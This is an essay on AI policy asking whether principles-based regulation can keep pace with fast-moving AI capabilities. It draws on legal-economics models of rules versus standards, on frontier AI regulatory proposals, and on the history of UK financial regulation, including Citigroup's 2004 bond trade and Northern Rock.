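# Can principles-based regulation keep pace with fast-moving AI capabilities?

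## The claim that AI changes too fast for binding rules

Principles-based regulation governs an industry through broad binding duties, such as a duty to treat customers fairly. Firms, regulators and courts then settle case by case what the duties require. Prescriptive regulation instead spells out exactly what a firm must do or sets an exact number for it to meet. Governments have used both for decades in finance, medicine and data protection, often within one statute, and both are now options for regulating artificial intelligence.

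The choice is harder for AI because AI moves quickly. Lawyers use the term "pacing problem" for the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it, and few of them doubt that AI has one. Most of the experts on European AI policy who answered the survey in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) expected AI development to outrun governments within the next decade, and thought this very undesirable. Where people part ways is over what to do about it. A good many commentators conclude that binding rules for AI are futile, and their argument runs roughly like this:

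1. AI systems change within months.
2. Making or amending a law takes years.
3. Legislators can describe only the technology they know, so the text of a law fixes the technology of the day.
4. An outdated law does more harm than no law.
5. So binding rules for AI should wait, or legislators should leave them out altogether.

The argument applies even to careful, well-advised legislators. By the time their bill passes, developers have replaced the systems it describes. Firms then build compliance departments around the old definitions, which gives the people in those departments a reason to defend them. Amending the law takes about as long as writing it did, so the outdated definitions stay in force. On this view, the legislature would have done better to pass nothing and let existing law deal with harms as they arise.

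People who claim that AI changes too fast for binding rules most often cite the EU's AI Act. Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) notes that the European Commission's original 2021 proposal did not define general-purpose AI and covered only systems built for specific purposes. ChatGPT was then released and reached 100 million users in two months, which had taken Facebook four and a half years. In December 2023 the EU institutions were still arguing over how the Act should cover such models, and the technical standards meant to supply its detail were later delayed as well.

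### How fast AI moves

The claim about speed is the easiest to check, and the evidence supports it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks AI agents can complete. Its staff time human experts on software tasks, set AI agents the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which each agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that, in its original data, this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is a little more than tripling each year. At that rate, if a bill takes three years to become law, AI agents can handle tasks about thirty-five times as long when it passes as when drafting began.

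METR's measure of AI capabilities has also had trouble keeping up. The organisation released a larger set of tasks in late January 2026, and its researchers were already trying to add longer ones before the best models exceeded the range it could measure. On 8 May, a little over three months after the release, they posted a notice on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current set.

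AI improved even faster in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 48 extremely hard problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of them, about 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% the following spring. That model scored 55% on the problems Epoch AI keeps private and 25% on those available to OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, so leaked answers do not explain the gain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports a score of 98%.

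AI capabilities do change within months, but that does not mean laws become outdated as quickly. A model that solves harder mathematics does not change what counts as fraud. A new model undermines a statute only where the wording depended on models being weaker, smaller, or built differently.

### Collingridge and Marchant

The argument predates the current AI boom. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge, thinking mostly about nuclear power, pollution and cars, described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are plain, but "control has become costly and slow".

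People who cite Collingridge's dilemma often leave out his advice for dealing with it, which Genus and Stirling (2018) emphasize in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He recommended keeping decisions correctable by maintaining several technical options so that nobody depends on a single one, preferring designs that tolerate mistakes, and watching for a technology becoming too entrenched to change. This is advice for deciding under ignorance, and waiting to learn more fits it poorly because the technology continues to become entrenched in the meantime.

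*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, did much to popularize the phrase "pacing problem". In it, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued that the gap was widening because technologies such as computing and DNA sequencing were improving exponentially while legislatures, agencies and courts had slowed down. Andrew Askland's introduction adds that regulations often address a "snapshot" of a technology that is already changing.

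One of Marchant's examples comes from air pollution. The US Congress tied its requirements for cutting ozone to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for changes to it, although it had ordered the Environmental Protection Agency in the same statute to upgrade the standard periodically. Once the agency did so, enforcing the old requirements unaltered would have been absurd. Congress could have avoided this failure fairly easily by referring to whatever standard was in force.

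Marchant, the scholar most associated with the pacing problem, took it as a reason to write binding law differently. His proposed remedies include faster rulemaking, sunset clauses (which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it) and compulsory periodic reviews. He also explicitly names principles-based regulation as a replacement for detailed prescriptive rules.

### The present advocates

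In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes the fullest recent case for legislating less. He argues that lawmakers cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge that good technology rules need, while large incumbents have that knowledge and will use it to shape the rules in their own favour. He also argues that officials enforce selectively, or too cautiously, because they are blamed for visible accidents but seldom for products that never appeared. Finally, he says rulemaking in the United States suffers from ossification, meaning that agencies must satisfy so many procedural requirements and prepare for so many lawsuits that they stop updating their rules.

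Dickinson would therefore rely mostly on the common law, the principles that judges have developed case by case in areas such as negligence, contract and fraud. If a chatbot libels someone, judges can apply existing defamation law or develop it to settle the case. Dickinson would allow new technologies by default and impose liability for the injuries they cause.

His main case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to catch hackers breaking into government and financial systems. In 1996 Congress extended it to practically every computer connected to the internet. As computers became common at work, the Act's ban on "exceeding authorized access" began to look as if it might cover an employee who checked private email there. Lower courts disagreed about this for decades, until the Supreme Court settled it in 2021 in the case of a police officer who had searched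 a licence-plate database for personal reasons. The justices held, six to three, that misusing information one is entitled to see does not break the Act.

The story does show a technology law ageing badly, but it gives less support to the proposed remedy. The wording that caused the trouble was broad and open-ended, much closer to a general standard than to a technical rule, and the courts, which Dickinson trusts to adapt the law, took until 2021 to resolve it.

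*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) makes a shorter version of the case and goes furthest in defending the claim that a bad law is worse than none. Dickinson and Frazier write that statutes are hard to change once businesses and compliance staff have settled around them, and that a large market can set the rule for everyone else. Their example is California's flammability rule for furniture, which in effect became a national standard and filled American homes with flame-retardant chemicals whose harmful health effects emerged only later. The harm was serious, but furniture had not changed. Scientists had learned something new about the chemicals, which can happen in even the slowest-changing industry.

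Dickinson and Frazier accept that some AI statutes will pass, and they want each to include a sunset clause, a sunrise clause that delays the start until the regulator can enforce the law, and a mandatory review of whether the law worked. They doubt that legislators will have the patience for any of these.

In *The Value of Waiting*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, makes an economic argument for waiting. He borrows the "real option" from finance, the right but not the obligation to make an investment later. A regulator who waits keeps such an option, and people who complain about regulatory lag tend to leave out the loss of that option when the regulator acts.

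As an invented example, suppose a permanent AI rule is worth 10 if the risk behind it is real and −8 if it is not, and the odds are even. Passing it now is worth 1 on average. Waiting a year to find out, and legislating only if the risk is real, is worth 5 minus *h*/2, where *h* is the harm that a real risk does in the unregulated year. Waiting is therefore better than passing the permanent rule if *h* is below 8. But the legislature could instead pass the rule with a one-year expiry date and renew it only if the risk is real. If the risk is not real, the rule lapses after a year in which it does harm *c*, so the expiring rule is worth 5 minus *c*/2. It is better than waiting whenever *c* is smaller than *h*.

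The option argument is therefore strongest against rules that are difficult to undo. If a rule really would lapse, the question is whether a year of needless regulation is worse than a year of unregulated harm, and the answer will differ from one AI risk to another. Rinehart's own claim is milder than "no rules". He points out that more than 500 regulations, standards and other federal documents already bear on AI in the United States, not counting consumer protection law.

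In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025), Thibault Schrepel, who teaches law at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, starts from the same worry but reaches a different conclusion. He checked eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 against fourteen criteria of adaptability. Most contain review clauses, which require officials to reassess a law on a schedule but leave it in force meanwhile. Reviews typically come after three or five years, and the first review of the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, is not due until 2030. Only the European Commission can start a revision of any of the eight laws. The AI Act lists technological breakthroughs among the grounds for revision, but it says that the Commission "may" propose changes on those grounds, and Schrepel would prefer "shall".

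Schrepel calls a future-proof legal text a fantasy because nobody can foresee what AI systems will be able to do. He wants rules designed to be revised, with fundamental principles fixed in the main statute, technical thresholds that officials can change quickly, and several bodies with the power to start a revision.

### Which laws the premises describe

These writers all accept that binding law should apply to AI companies. Dickinson relies on negligence and fraud law, which binds everyone, and Schrepel wants liability and fundamental rights in primary legislation. They object only to legal text that describes a particular technology in detail and can't be changed quickly. A rule triggered by a certain model size does tie the law to current technology, but a duty not to deceive customers hardly does. A statute may take years to amend, but an annex that the legislature has let an agency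 edit may take much less time.

The history of regulation partly supports this reply. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and rejects the extreme reading of Collingridge, on which control always comes too early or too late, as "clearly refuted by historical experience". Regulators coped well with new technologies whose risks took familiar forms, such as air pollutants. They also coped with nuclear power and aviation, where engineers could build several layers of safety into a small number of sites or a few standard designs. They did worse where the mechanism of harm was new, where the harm depended on how people responded to the technology, and where the technology was a diffuse and weakly defined capability. General-purpose AI fits that last description well, though the record leaves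 open whether it is one of the hard cases.

Broad wording does not guarantee that a law will last, either. Congress wrote the US Copyright Act of 1976 to cover works fixed in any medium "now known or later developed", but home video recorders, streaming and now AI have all produced disputes its drafters did not foresee.

It helps to separate five kinds of regime. The descriptions of prescriptive, principle-based and outcome-based regulation broadly follow Margan's *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for actuaries. The AI examples are illustrations.

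| Regime | What it is | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | A requirement to do an exact thing or meet an exact number, so that checking compliance takes little judgement | A developer must notify the regulator before training any model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. |
| Principle | A broad binding duty whose meaning firms, regulators and courts settle case by case | A lender that uses AI must treat applicants fairly. |
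| Outcome-based duty | A binding duty to achieve a stated result by whatever method the firm chooses | A diagnostic AI system must miss no more tumours than experienced radiologists do. |
| Sunset clause | A provision that ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it | A ban on AI companions for children lapses after three years unless legislators vote to keep it. |
| Delegated technical standard | Detailed requirements that a legislature leaves to an agency or standards body to write and update | Parliament requires high-risk AI to be accurate, and a standards body writes the tests and revises them. |

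These five options can be combined. Prescriptive rules, principles and outcome-based duties differ in what they require of a firm, while a sunset clause limits how long any of them lasts and delegation determines who writes them. Each also has drawbacks. Margan notes that outcome-based duties can tempt firms to hit the stated result without dealing with the underlying problem, and that principles work only where firms and regulators trust one another. Precise rules take more work to write than principles but less to apply.

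Most laws mix several kinds of provision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) recommends that AI law combine a statute of broad, technology-neutral principles with guidance (a regulator's published reading of the law, usually not binding) that is easier to amend. The EU has a similar arrangement in which the more easily amended part is also binding. Through delegated acts, the Commission can change "non-essential elements" of a law without the full legislative procedure, provided neither the Parliament nor the Council objects. Emborg, who favours wide use of this power for AI, concedes that it somewhat reduces democratic legitimacy.

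### Telling when a rule has gone out of date

Eight regulatory histories help show whether the mixtures work in practice: UK financial regulation, payment rules in Europe and the UK, European data protection, US regulation of medical software, computing-power thresholds in AI laws, the EU AI Act, laws with expiry dates, and US action on AI in 2026 without a federal statute. Comparing them requires terms with fixed meanings.

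A provision is stale once someone has changed or waived it because the technology moved, or once documentary evidence shows that it misses cases its drafters meant to cover. Its working life is the time from when it takes effect to the first clear evidence that it is stale, and its repair time is the time from that evidence to a working replacement. These definitions need slight broadening to fit the US computer-crime law, because the Act covered too much, while the usual complaint is that a law covers too little. If the count starts at the 1996 extension and Dickinson is right that ordinary computer use had outgrown the Act by the early 2000s, its working life was at most several years and the repair took about two decades.

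It also matters which part of a provision fails first. It could be the scope, meaning the definition of who or what the law covers, as happened to the AI Act's 2021 draft before it became law. It could be a number or a prescribed method, or the underlying duty may turn out to be the wrong thing to require. If scopes, numbers and methods fail while duties last, the futility argument is right about the details of AI law but wrong about binding law as such. The argument is much stronger if the duties fail too.

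Eight selected histories cannot settle this the way a large random sample might. Well-documented cases probably over-represent rules that failed in public, because people have little reason to write about a provision that keeps working. Some of the laws are also too recent to judge fairly. A statute from 2024 cannot yet have lasted ten years, so for recent laws without visible failures, the working life observed so far is only a minimum.

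Amendment dates are also unreliable evidence, because legislators change laws for reasons that may have little to do with technology, such as the fall of a government, successful lobbying or a scandal. According to Dickinson, California's legislature rushed through its consumer privacy act in 2018 to head off a stricter ballot initiative funded by a wealthy property developer. Conversely, a law that has not been amended may still work well, or it may need changes that a deadlocked legislature cannot pass.

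## What it costs to write a precise rule that will go out of date

Legal economists have a fairly good account of the tradeoffs between precise and broad legal wording, and many of them start from Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). (Kaplow's "standard" is a principle, not a technical standard.) Lawmakers who write a rule work out once, in advance, what the law requires in each situation, whereas a principle leaves that work to everyone who has to obey or enforce the law, each time they apply it.

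Speed limits are the standard example. Officials have to study roads, crashes and stopping distances to set a sensible limit of 55 miles an hour, but a police officer then needs only a radar gun to enforce it. A principle such as "drive with reasonable care" takes a minute to write, but each time a crash ends up in court, the judge or jury has to reconstruct the weather, the traffic and the state of the road. Kaplow adds that the choice affects how people behave. Drivers tend to keep to a numerical limit because they can easily check it, whereas courts decide much of what a principle requires only after drivers have acted.

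Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when lawmakers or judges supply the detail, so a rule need not be more complicated than a principle. A rule can be as short as a speed limit or as long as a tax code, and a court applying a principle can weigh two facts or fifty. An AI company under a one-line duty to be safe may therefore face very detailed requirements, which it learns later than it would under a precise rule.

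### How long a rule has to last

A legislature pays for research and drafting once, while firms and officials save something each time they apply the rule. How often they apply it therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a precise rule costs *F* more to write than a principle would, lasts *T* years before it goes out of date, and saves *d* each time someone applies it, which happens *n* times a year. Over its working life the rule saves *n* × *d* × *T*, so it pays for itself if

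*T* > *F* / (*n* × *d*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a precise rule costs $5 million (*F*) in research, consultation, drafting and lawsuits, and saves $10,000 (*d*) in lawyers' and officials' time whenever a firm applies it. If a thousand firms apply it once a year, it saves $10 million a year and pays for itself in six months. If only ten do, it saves $100,000 a year and has to last 50 years to recover its cost.

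The argument that AI changes too fast for precise rules is based only on *T*. On these figures, a rule that will be out of date in two years is still worth writing if firms and officials apply it more than 250 times a year.

A precise rule would be applied often to the many employers and lenders that use AI, and rarely to the few companies that train the most capable models. This is a weaker argument for regulating those few companies by principles than it looks, because the saving per application also varies. Deciding whether one very capable model is safe enough to release could occupy a team of specialists for months. If a clear test saved $1 million each time, ten applications a year would repay the $5 million cost of writing it in six months, just as a thousand applications saving $10,000 each would.

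### When the precise rule gets the wrong answer

The calculation so far assumes that the rule gives the same answers a careful judge would. Diver's 1983 article *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* explains why it often doesn't. For Diver, a good rule is transparent (everyone understands its words in the same way), accessible (people can apply it without much effort), and congruent (its results match what the lawmaker wanted). Improving one of these qualities usually damages another.

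Diver's example is a rule for when airline pilots must stop flying. The law could forbid anyone to fly after their sixtieth birthday, which is clear but grounds healthy pilots and lets some unfit younger ones carry on. It could forbid flying by anyone who poses an "unreasonable risk of an accident", which is closer to the aim, but two doctors may read it differently. Or it could set out tables combining age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on, which might sort pilots accurately but would be laborious to use. Exceptions to the age limit don't help much, because someone then has to define who is fit enough for one. "Reasonably healthy" is vague, and a test such as running five miles in forty minutes is clear but has little to do with flying.

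Mistakes like these reduce *d* in the formula. If a rule grounds enough good pilots, *d* is negative, and applying the rule more often makes things worse.

The age limit was a real American rule, adopted in 1959, and Diver found its wording virtually unchanged in 1982. It was inaccurate from the start, but it did not go out of date because pilots kept ageing at much the same rate. A precise number lasts if the thing it measures stays the same, but several AI laws rely on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which keeps changing.

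Diver also explains why agencies and legislatures word rules differently. Agencies with heavy caseloads favour clear rules because they lack the resources to argue over each case. Of four agencies Diver had studied, the mine safety regulator had the most cases and the clearest standard for setting penalties. Legislatures favour vaguer wording because it is easier for many people with different values to agree on. A broadly worded AI statute may therefore reflect disagreement among its drafters more than foresight about technology. Diver concludes that the best degree of precision varies from rule to rule and that "generalizations about optimal rule precision are inherently suspect". That includes the generalization that fast-moving technology should be regulated by principles.

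### Time spent out of date

Officials who discover a mistake in a rule can amend it, but Diver points out that amending costs money and that the faulty rule goes on doing damage until they finish. How much of the time a rule spends in this state depends on its working life, *T*, and its repair time, *L*. If each replacement lasts as long as the original and takes as long to repair, the rule is out of date for this share of the time:

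*L* / (*T* + *L*)

A rule that works for two years and takes three to repair is out of date 60% of the time. If an agency can repair the same rule in six months, the share falls to 20%. For the American computer-crime statute, which worked for perhaps five years and took about twenty to repair, the share is 80%.

Only the ratio of *L* to *T* matters here, so halving the repair time helps as much as doubling the working life. Lawmakers have little control over how fast AI changes, but they can shorten repairs by letting an agency edit the numbers. Fast repair does not reduce the cost of each new version, though. An agency that rewrote a $5 million rule every six months would spend $10 million a year, which would cancel out everything the rule saved at a thousand applications.

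Courts can also update law, and commentators who want fewer AI statutes would leave most of that work to them. Schwartz and Scott (2021), in *Obsolescence*, describe how this worked in commercial contract law, which American courts largely made until the early twentieth century. The courts' rules were efficient when new, and judges updated them as commerce changed. But the rules were few and the process was slow, so public and private bodies began to write commercial statutes.

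The damage an outdated rule does also depends on what other law surrounds it. If the rule does *h* more harm a year while it awaits repair than a principle alone would, its net value over one full cycle is *n* × *d* × *T* − *F* − *h* × *L*. In the earlier example of a thousand applications a year, with a two-year working life and a three-year repair, the rule saves $20 million and costs $5 million to write. It is therefore better than a principle alone unless it does more than $5 million of extra harm in each year of waiting.

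An outdated rule makes firms do pointless work to comply and fails to cover new kinds of harmful conduct. If the law also imposes a general duty, that conduct is still unlawful, and a regulator with the power to waive the rule can stop the pointless work. If the law has neither, a legislature has to fix both problems. Keeping a general duty alongside precise rules is therefore an easy safeguard against outdated rules, but only if someone enforces it.

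### How much detail to choose

Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, a 2004 working paper, turned the choice between rules and principles into a sliding scale. (They published a later version as *On the optimal specificity of legal rules* (2007).) Their lawmaker picks a level of detail, *s*, to get as much as possible out of

*n* × *V*(*s*, *ω*) − *F*(*s*) − *n* × *C*(*s*)

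Here *V* is the value of the law each time somebody applies it, *ω* (omega) is the rate at which the law goes out of date, *F* is the cost of writing it and *C* is the cost of settling one case under it. More detail makes the law more informative and cases cheaper to settle, but each addition helps less and costs more to write than the one before. The lawmaker should add detail until the cost of writing the next addition equals its total benefit across all the cases.

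They conclude from this that a rule should be more detailed if it is used more often, as in the break-even calculation, and less detailed if it goes out of date faster. If both happen together, the best level of detail can rise or fall. Laws that are hard to amend should also be less detailed. Their example is the civil codes of continental Europe, where changing one article may mean changing others.

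Officials and courts will probably apply AI law more often as more companies use AI each year. The technology is also changing quickly, but that alone doesn't show that AI law should avoid detail. The choice also depends on how often the law will be applied.

The result about obsolescence is also less surprising than it looks, because Fon and Parisi assume that detail is worth less when the law goes out of date faster. That assumption is reasonable for a rule about the design of a particular product, but less clearly so for a detailed rule about, say, how a company must report accidents, which could outlast several generations of the technology.

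They test the model against history by counting the provisions in European civil codes, treating more provisions on a subject as a sign of more detail.

| Code | Property | Contracts and sales | Torts (liability for injuries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, 1804 | 194 | 387 | 5 |
| Italian, 1865 | 278 | 275 | 5 |
| German, 1900 | 442 | 273 | 30 |
| Draft European, 2004 | not covered | 267 | 62 |

They attribute the brevity of French tort law, which had five articles, to the industrial revolution, which kept producing new kinds of accident and would have made detailed provisions obsolete. They suggest that French property law was brief because the end of feudalism had unsettled it, and that it became more detailed in later codes as the subject settled.

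The property figures fit this explanation. The tort figures fit less well, because the industrial revolution had barely reached France in 1804, while Germany, which wrote six times as many tort provisions, was industrializing rapidly in the decades before 1900. Counting provisions is also a crude way to measure detail. The counts show that drafters varied the level of detail between subjects within one code, which AI legislators could also do, but they are weak evidence that the drafters were responding to the speed of change. Fon and Parisi advise caution in using these patterns as a guide for new laws.

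### Principles first for frontier AI

The most developed application of this reasoning to AI concerns frontier systems, meaning general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most capable existing systems. In *From Principles to Rules*, a handbook chapter they have since revised, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) ask policymakers to set a limit on how specific each requirement should be and to decide separately who should specify it. For instance, a statute might tell developers to keep the files that make up a trained model secure, and leave a regulator, a standards body or the developers to settle what "secure" means.

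They work through nine safety practices in this way, including testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting those files from theft, reporting vulnerabilities and labelling AI-generated material. Their scale runs from a broad requirement that frontier systems "should be safe and secure" to a narrow one that "models must be fine-tuned using reinforcement learning from human feedback", a training method that relies on people's judgements of a model's answers. A legislature that enacted the narrow version would write one training technique into law, and companies that found a safer one would have to keep using the old one.

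They recommend that policymakers begin mostly with broad principles, though some requirements could be rules from the start. Regulators and independent third parties should closely oversee how developers comply, and governments should urgently build up the regulators' capacity. Over time, the law should probably rely more on rules.

The proposal rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be preferable if these turn out to be wrong:

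- People understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and the risks are changing fast.
- Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
- Regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules.
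- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

The assumptions that risks are poorly understood and safety practices are immature imply that *T* is short and that a rule written now would probably also get the wrong answers. The assumptions about regulators and incentives are more open to doubt, because they seem to undermine the proposal they are meant to support. A regulator with little expertise will find it hard to enforce a principle, and a developer whose interests differ from the public's is an awkward choice to interpret one.

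### Whether regulators can judge

Schuett and colleagues address the problem of expertise by assuming that regulators are better at judging than at drafting. That is plausible, since it is easier to spot a poor safety plan than to write a good one for every company. But principles require regulators to judge repeatedly, which is where Kaplow locates the cost. A government that adopts principles to avoid the work of writing rules will immediately need more skilled supervisors.

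AI systems have also become harder to evaluate as they have become more general. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares general-purpose models with systems built for one task, such as screening job applicants. Evaluators know what a screening system is supposed to predict and can test it on the kinds of input it will meet, and a second evaluator running the same test should get the same result. General-purpose models have no single task to test, so evaluators measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, and the scores may have little to do with how well a model performs a particular task.

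A supervisor therefore cannot always check a developer's safety claims by rerunning a test. That weakens the assumption about judging, but it does not strengthen the case for detailed rules, because a rule requiring a set testing protocol needs a protocol that works. Drafting and judging both get harder, and the difference in difficulty between them may not change much.

Wang and colleagues would instead aim regulation at the uses and effects of AI and use technical measurements of models sparingly. The features shared by all uses of a general-purpose model are mostly technical, such as its size or the computing power used to train it. These are easy to define and measure but poor indicators of harm, so rules built on them end up broad but shallow. In Diver's terms, such rules are transparent but not congruent. Wang and colleagues also cite a New Mexico bill that defines AI broadly enough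 to include systems that generate content, yet requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output, which makes sense for a credit score but hardly any for a chatbot.

The two proposals are closer than they seem, since Schuett and colleagues use computing power only as a first filter to decide which developers must assess their risks in depth. The proposals differ over where the danger arises. Bad legal advice or a biased hiring decision depends on how someone uses a model, so the law can deal with it at that point. The risk from theft of the model itself, or from a capability that would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands, exists before any particular use, so a law that covers only uses would address it late. The work of writing precise rules is also easier to justify for uses, because officials would apply those rules to thousands of businesses.

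### Whether developers will comply in substance

Under a principle, the company is the first to decide what the law requires of it. Economic comparisons of rules and principles often assume that everyone knows the cost of complying, but a developer usually knows far better than its regulator what a safety measure would cost. It can claim that a measure is too expensive to be "reasonable", and the regulator may struggle to check. A company can also engage in what scholars of regulation call symbolic compliance, writing policies, filling in templates and appointing committees while building its products as before.

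*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how companies handle broad commitments. It reviews 161 studies, published from 2019 to August 2025, in which researchers interviewed, surveyed or otherwise worked with people in the AI industry. "Responsible AI" here covers fairness, privacy, safety, transparency and similar aims. The review found that more practitioners know about the issues, the work has become more professional and routine, and more companies use toolkits and guidelines. But practitioners still often lack training and support from their employers, and the toolkits and guidelines often do not suit the products they are building.

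That is roughly what one would expect if companies found it easier to adopt the visible parts of responsible AI than to change their daily work. Deng and colleagues therefore warn against treating responsible-AI measures as isolated "compliance artifacts" and want regulation to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance.

The review is limited as evidence about frontier developers. It covers the whole industry, and most of the studies it draws on relied on interviews, which are better at showing what practitioners think they lack than what their employers' products do. Only two of the studies ran controlled experiments. Some of the reviewers work for Microsoft, a large AI developer, but if anything that makes their criticism of industry practice more credible. The review shows that weak support for safety work is common, but not that companies are deliberately faking compliance.

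Precise rules would not obviously prevent empty compliance better than broad principles would. Schuett and colleagues note that specific rules can encourage box-ticking, and a company can follow a testing protocol exactly while learning nothing from it. Under either approach, a regulator can guard against this by checking what a company changed after finding a problem, as well as whether it has documented its process. UK financial regulation is the nearest long-running precedent for supervising companies under broad duties.

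Deng and colleagues also suggest that policymakers use the prospect of regulation to get companies to build their capacity for this work. This supports enacting principles early and announcing that rules will follow, because companies that expect inspections have a reason to hire and train people in advance.

Comparing the costs of rules and principles gives a rough test for when to write a precise rule. While supervisors are still meeting new questions, a precise rule would probably be wrong or soon out of date. It becomes cheaper to write the rule once they are answering the same question for many companies and the answer has stopped changing from one generation of models to the next. By then *n* and *T* have risen, and *F* has fallen because supervisors have already done most of the research the rule needs.

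## UK financial regulation from broad principles to the Consumer Duty

In December 2001 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's new single regulator for banks, insurers and investment firms, brought eleven Principles for Businesses into force. Most are a sentence long. Principle 2 requires a firm to conduct its business with due skill, care and diligence, Principle 4 to maintain adequate financial resources, and Principle 6 to pay due regard to the interests of its customers and treat them fairly. The FSA's successor still enforces the principles twenty-five years later.

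*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) traces the Financial Services Authority's principles to ten that its predecessor, the Securities and Investments Board, issued in 1992. According to the paper, the Board was struggling for authority with industry bodies that wrote their own rulebooks. It could not order them to change a rule, only withdraw their recognition, which was too drastic to be much use. Principles that bound every firm gave the Board more power over these bodies, and this was a more important reason for writing them than durability.

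By 2007 the FSA was promoting a "more principles-based" approach, and durability had become one of its four reasons for doing so. The other three were that detailed rules had failed to stop firms mis-selling financial products, that senior managers and small firms could not find their way through so much detail, and that long rulebooks encouraged firms to follow the letter of the rules and ignore their purpose. The FSA's own rulebook still ran to several thousand pages, and EU law limited how much it could cut. The UK regime has therefore always been a mixture of principles and rules.

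### How a principle becomes a demand

On 2 August 2004, Citigroup traders in London sold more than €11 billion of eurozone government bonds in about 18 seconds, largely through an electronic trading platform whose members had committed to keep quoting prices. Prices fell, and within the hour the traders bought some of the bonds back more cheaply. The following June the FSA made Citigroup pay £13.9 million, including roughly £10 million in profit from the trade. It relied on Principle 2 and on Principle 3, which requires firms to control their affairs responsibly and effectively. Electronic trading had made possible a strategy that rule-writers had not planned for, and the FSA acted against it in under a year without writing new rules.

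Most firms learn what a principle requires through guidance and supervision. The FSA published guidance on what treating customers fairly meant, including six outcomes customers should be able to expect. Its supervisors visited firms, asked for records, compared companies that sold the same product, and published examples of good and poor practice. Other firms then copied the good examples. If supervisors found a serious breach, enforcement staff could seek a fine, and the firm could appeal to a specialist tribunal.

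Courts otherwise had little to do with enforcement, which Black identifies as a major difference from the United States. She also notes that early tribunal decisions seemed to demand considerable precision about what the FSA had told firms to do. Customers cannot sue a firm merely for breaching a principle, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what would be fair and reasonable and can order compensation.

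### Black's seven paradoxes

Critics of principles-based regulation call it lax, and its supporters call it flexible. Black thinks both can be right about different parts of the same regime, and sets out seven paradoxes to explain why.

| Paradox | What principles can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Make the regulator's aims clear to managers | Lawyers may find them harder to interpret than rules |
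| Communication | Tell firms the purpose behind a requirement | Broad wording can also get in the way of the message |
| Compliance | Let firms find new ways to comply | Firms that can't tell what enforcers will accept play safe |
| Enforcement | Let regulators act on conduct they did not foresee | Regulators become cautious, above all when politicians do not back tough action |
| Internal management | Give compliance departments more scope | Weak departments cannot cope with the extra work |
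| Ethics | Encourage an ethical culture | Firms treat compliance as a risk to manage, which stunts that culture |
| Trust | Build trust between firms and regulators | The system needs that trust before it can start working |

The paradoxes of compliance and enforcement matter most for a technology that changes quickly. A principle leaves a firm free to try a better method, but a nervous firm will copy whatever the regulator approved last year. A regulator may have all the legal power it needs to deal with something new but hesitate to use it. Black argues that detailed rules do not necessarily avoid these problems.

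She also distinguishes between having principles in the rulebook and regulating in a principles-based way, because a regulator can do one without the other. British Columbia enacted a principles-based securities law in 2004 and never brought it into force, but its securities commission changed its style of supervision anyway. A regime can also have good principles on paper and fail because its supervisors seldom ask whether firms are following them.

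### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a mortgage lender in the north-east of England that raised most of its money on financial markets instead of from savers. When those markets froze in August 2007, it could not replace its borrowing. In September its customers queued to withdraw their savings, the first run on a British bank since the nineteenth century. The government nationalised it in February 2008.

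The FSA's internal auditors published *The Supervision of Northern Rock: A Lessons Learned Review* in March 2008. They found that supervisors had not pressed the bank's management hard enough about the weaknesses of its business model as markets changed, and that senior FSA staff had not checked the quality of the supervision. The FSA had also assigned too few people to the bank, made poor use of information it already held, and allowed three years between full assessments. Black quotes the blunter judgement of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises financial regulators, that this was a "substantial failure of regulation".

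The wording of the principles is hard to blame. A supervisor who wanted to know whether Northern Rock could survive a few months without market funding could have relied on Principle 3 (risk management) and Principle 4 (financial resources). Precise rules did not save the bank either. In June 2007 the FSA approved Northern Rock's use of its own risk models under new international capital rules, which reduced the capital it had to hold, and the bank announced a higher dividend. *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) later concluded that the crisis had given the reputation of principles-based regulation "a severe battering" and that detailed rules had done little better.

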